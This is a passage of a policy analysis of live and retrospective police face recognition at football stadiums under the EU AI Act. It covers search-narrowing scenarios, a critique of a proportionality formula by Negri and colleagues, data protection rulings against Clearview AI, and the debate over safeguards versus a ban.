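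The table shows the results of making the three changes one after another, assuming that 2,000 searches remain after the second change, that half of those cases are solved through tickets and officers, and that enrolled people make up the same share of searches throughout.

| | Searches a season | Correct matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 5,000 | 95 | about 25 |
| Without people never convicted | 5,000 | 90 | about 10 |
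| Violence only | 2,000 | 36 | about 4 |
| Other methods first | 1,000 | 18 | about 2 |

With the second change, 54 people who lit flares would no longer be found this way. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much danger they caused, which the force should be able to show from its incident records. The third change has a much smaller drawback, because officers identify many of the same people by other means.

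The force also needs time limits. It could delete recordings after 30 days unless they show an incident, remove people from the database when their stadium ban or conviction expires, and approve the whole system for one season at a time. It should renew the approval only if the 18 remaining matches led to charges that officers could not have brought without the system.

### Testing a formula for proportionality

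*Face Recognition: to Deploy or not to Deploy?* (Negri, Hupont and Gomez, 2024) proposes a more formal method, designed for live searches, that weighs the loss of privacy against the harm the wanted person could cause. Privacy loss has three levels: streets, then stadiums and airports, then stations and shopping centres. Harm has two levels: threats to individual lives, such as murder or kidnapping, and then terrorist attacks.

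Each combination forms a rectangle on a graph, with harm on the horizontal axis and privacy loss on the vertical one. The following line separates acceptable from unacceptable uses:

acceptable privacy loss = w × h^r − t

Here h is the harm, w is the probability that the wanted person will appear, and r is the system's reliability, from 0 to 1. The value of t is 0 for a deployment of less than a week, 0.25 for a couple of weeks and 0.5 for more than a month. A deployment is proportionate if more than half of its rectangle lies below the line.

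For a short deployment of a perfect system, the line is straight, so it only has to pass above the centre of the rectangle. With rectangles of equal size, privacy level n and harm level m, the condition becomes:

w > (2n − 1) ÷ (2m − 1) × rectangle height ÷ rectangle width

The shape of the rectangles represents how much a society values privacy. Negri and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes, which give these results for a stadium:

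| Society's attitude | Height ÷ width | Probability needed for a terrorist | Probability needed for a murderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant of face recognition | 3/13 | over 23% | over 69% |
| Moderate | 3/9 | over 33% | over 100%, so never |
| Protective of privacy | 3/5 | over 60% | over 180%, so never |

The decision can therefore depend on a ratio that nobody has measured, as Negri and colleagues acknowledge. In a moderate society, the police could not search a stadium for a murderer even if they were certain he was inside, which few people would accept.

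The units cause another problem. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, a harm of 0.25 stays at 0.25 if the system is perfectly reliable but rises to 0.5 if its reliability, r, is 0.5, so a worse system would make the search look more acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 100, lower reliability makes the search look less acceptable for most values, as it should, but the deduction for a long deployment has almost no effect.

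Negri and colleagues applied the method to the Danish football club Brøndby, which used live recognition to look for up to 100 banned supporters in crowds of about 14,000. The supporters' offences were less serious than the lowest level of harm on the method's scale, so the method did not recommend the system. It would not recommend one for flares or ordinary fights in the stadium example either. That seems right for most flares, but the scale has no level for an assault that leaves someone permanently disabled.

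The formula also leaves out the reference database, although false matches affect the people in it. The formula's factors are still a useful prompt for an impact assessment. The force should write down the expected harm, the number of people affected, the duration and the error rates, and then argue its case in words.

### What courts and authorities have decided

Decisions on the use of live biometric identification by police under the Act are still rare. Dostupný advokát's *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, an article on a Czech legal site, describes what it calls the first such court decision, which relied on recital 35. According to the article, the court considered whether the technology worked, whether the place was publicly accessible, the circumstances of the case and the effect on people's rights.

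This is a sensible reading of the law, but Recital 35 is an unexpected source for it because the recital mainly requires an express and specific authorisation for each use. The duty to weigh the circumstances and the effects on people's rights comes from Article 5(2), which is binding. A police force preparing a request should therefore base it on that article.

Data protection authorities have a longer record of enforcement, mostly against companies. Clearview AI collected photos of faces from the internet and sold searches of them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch authority rejected the argument that other people's interest in fighting crime gave a lawful basis for processing the biometric data. Italy's authority found breaches of the fairness and transparency principles. Both authorities imposed large fines. These decisions predate the high-risk rules, but a football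 club would be unwise to rely on crime prevention alone to justify searching supporters' faces.

### Safeguards or a ban?

Governments that want live recognition argue that serious crime justifies it. When Sweden proposed its law in 2025, Justice Minister Gunnar Strömmer said that the police "must have access to effective tools" against gangs, according to Protothema's *The Swedish government is promoting a bill*. When London's police tested live recognition in 2019, the cameras scanned about 10,100 pedestrians, and 13 matches led to three arrests, according to Negri and colleagues. A similar trial the year before scanned about 10,000 faces and led to no arrests. Neither trial shows whether ordinary police work would have found the same people.

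During the negotiations, in 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces (Menéndez González and Mobilio, 2025, *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*). The European Parliament supported a full ban on live use in June 2023 but gave it up in the final compromise (Biometric Update, *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*). An investigation named France as the main force behind the exceptions, with support from Italy, Hungary and Sweden, among others (Biometric Update, *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*).

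EDRi wants states to go further than the Act, and points out that they can ban both live searches and searches of recordings. Its objection applies even to accurate systems, because these can also deter people from lawful protest, and a court order that people never hear about does not reassure them.

Negri and colleagues cite a British survey of 4,109 adults and an Australian one of 2,291, in which people were open to police use of these systems if it had a demonstrable benefit and came with rules and privacy safeguards. It is therefore important to know whether the safeguards work. The yearly reports may not show this. If courts approved 990 of 1,000 requests for live searches, the police might have asked only in strong cases, or the judges might have approved whatever they received. An independent body would have to read a sample of the requests to find out which had happened.

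The argument for a ban is strongest for live searches of crowds, because the software has to process every passing face to find one. A search of recordings can start with a single face and a specific offence, so strict limits can remove much more of the harm. But the Act doesn't require outside approval for the most common search of this kind, the initial identification of a suspect. Article 26(10) allows member states to close that gap with stricter laws. These could require an independent authority to approve the database and the list of offences each season and to examine a random sample of searches afterwards, without requiring a judge to approve every search for a man who punched a steward.
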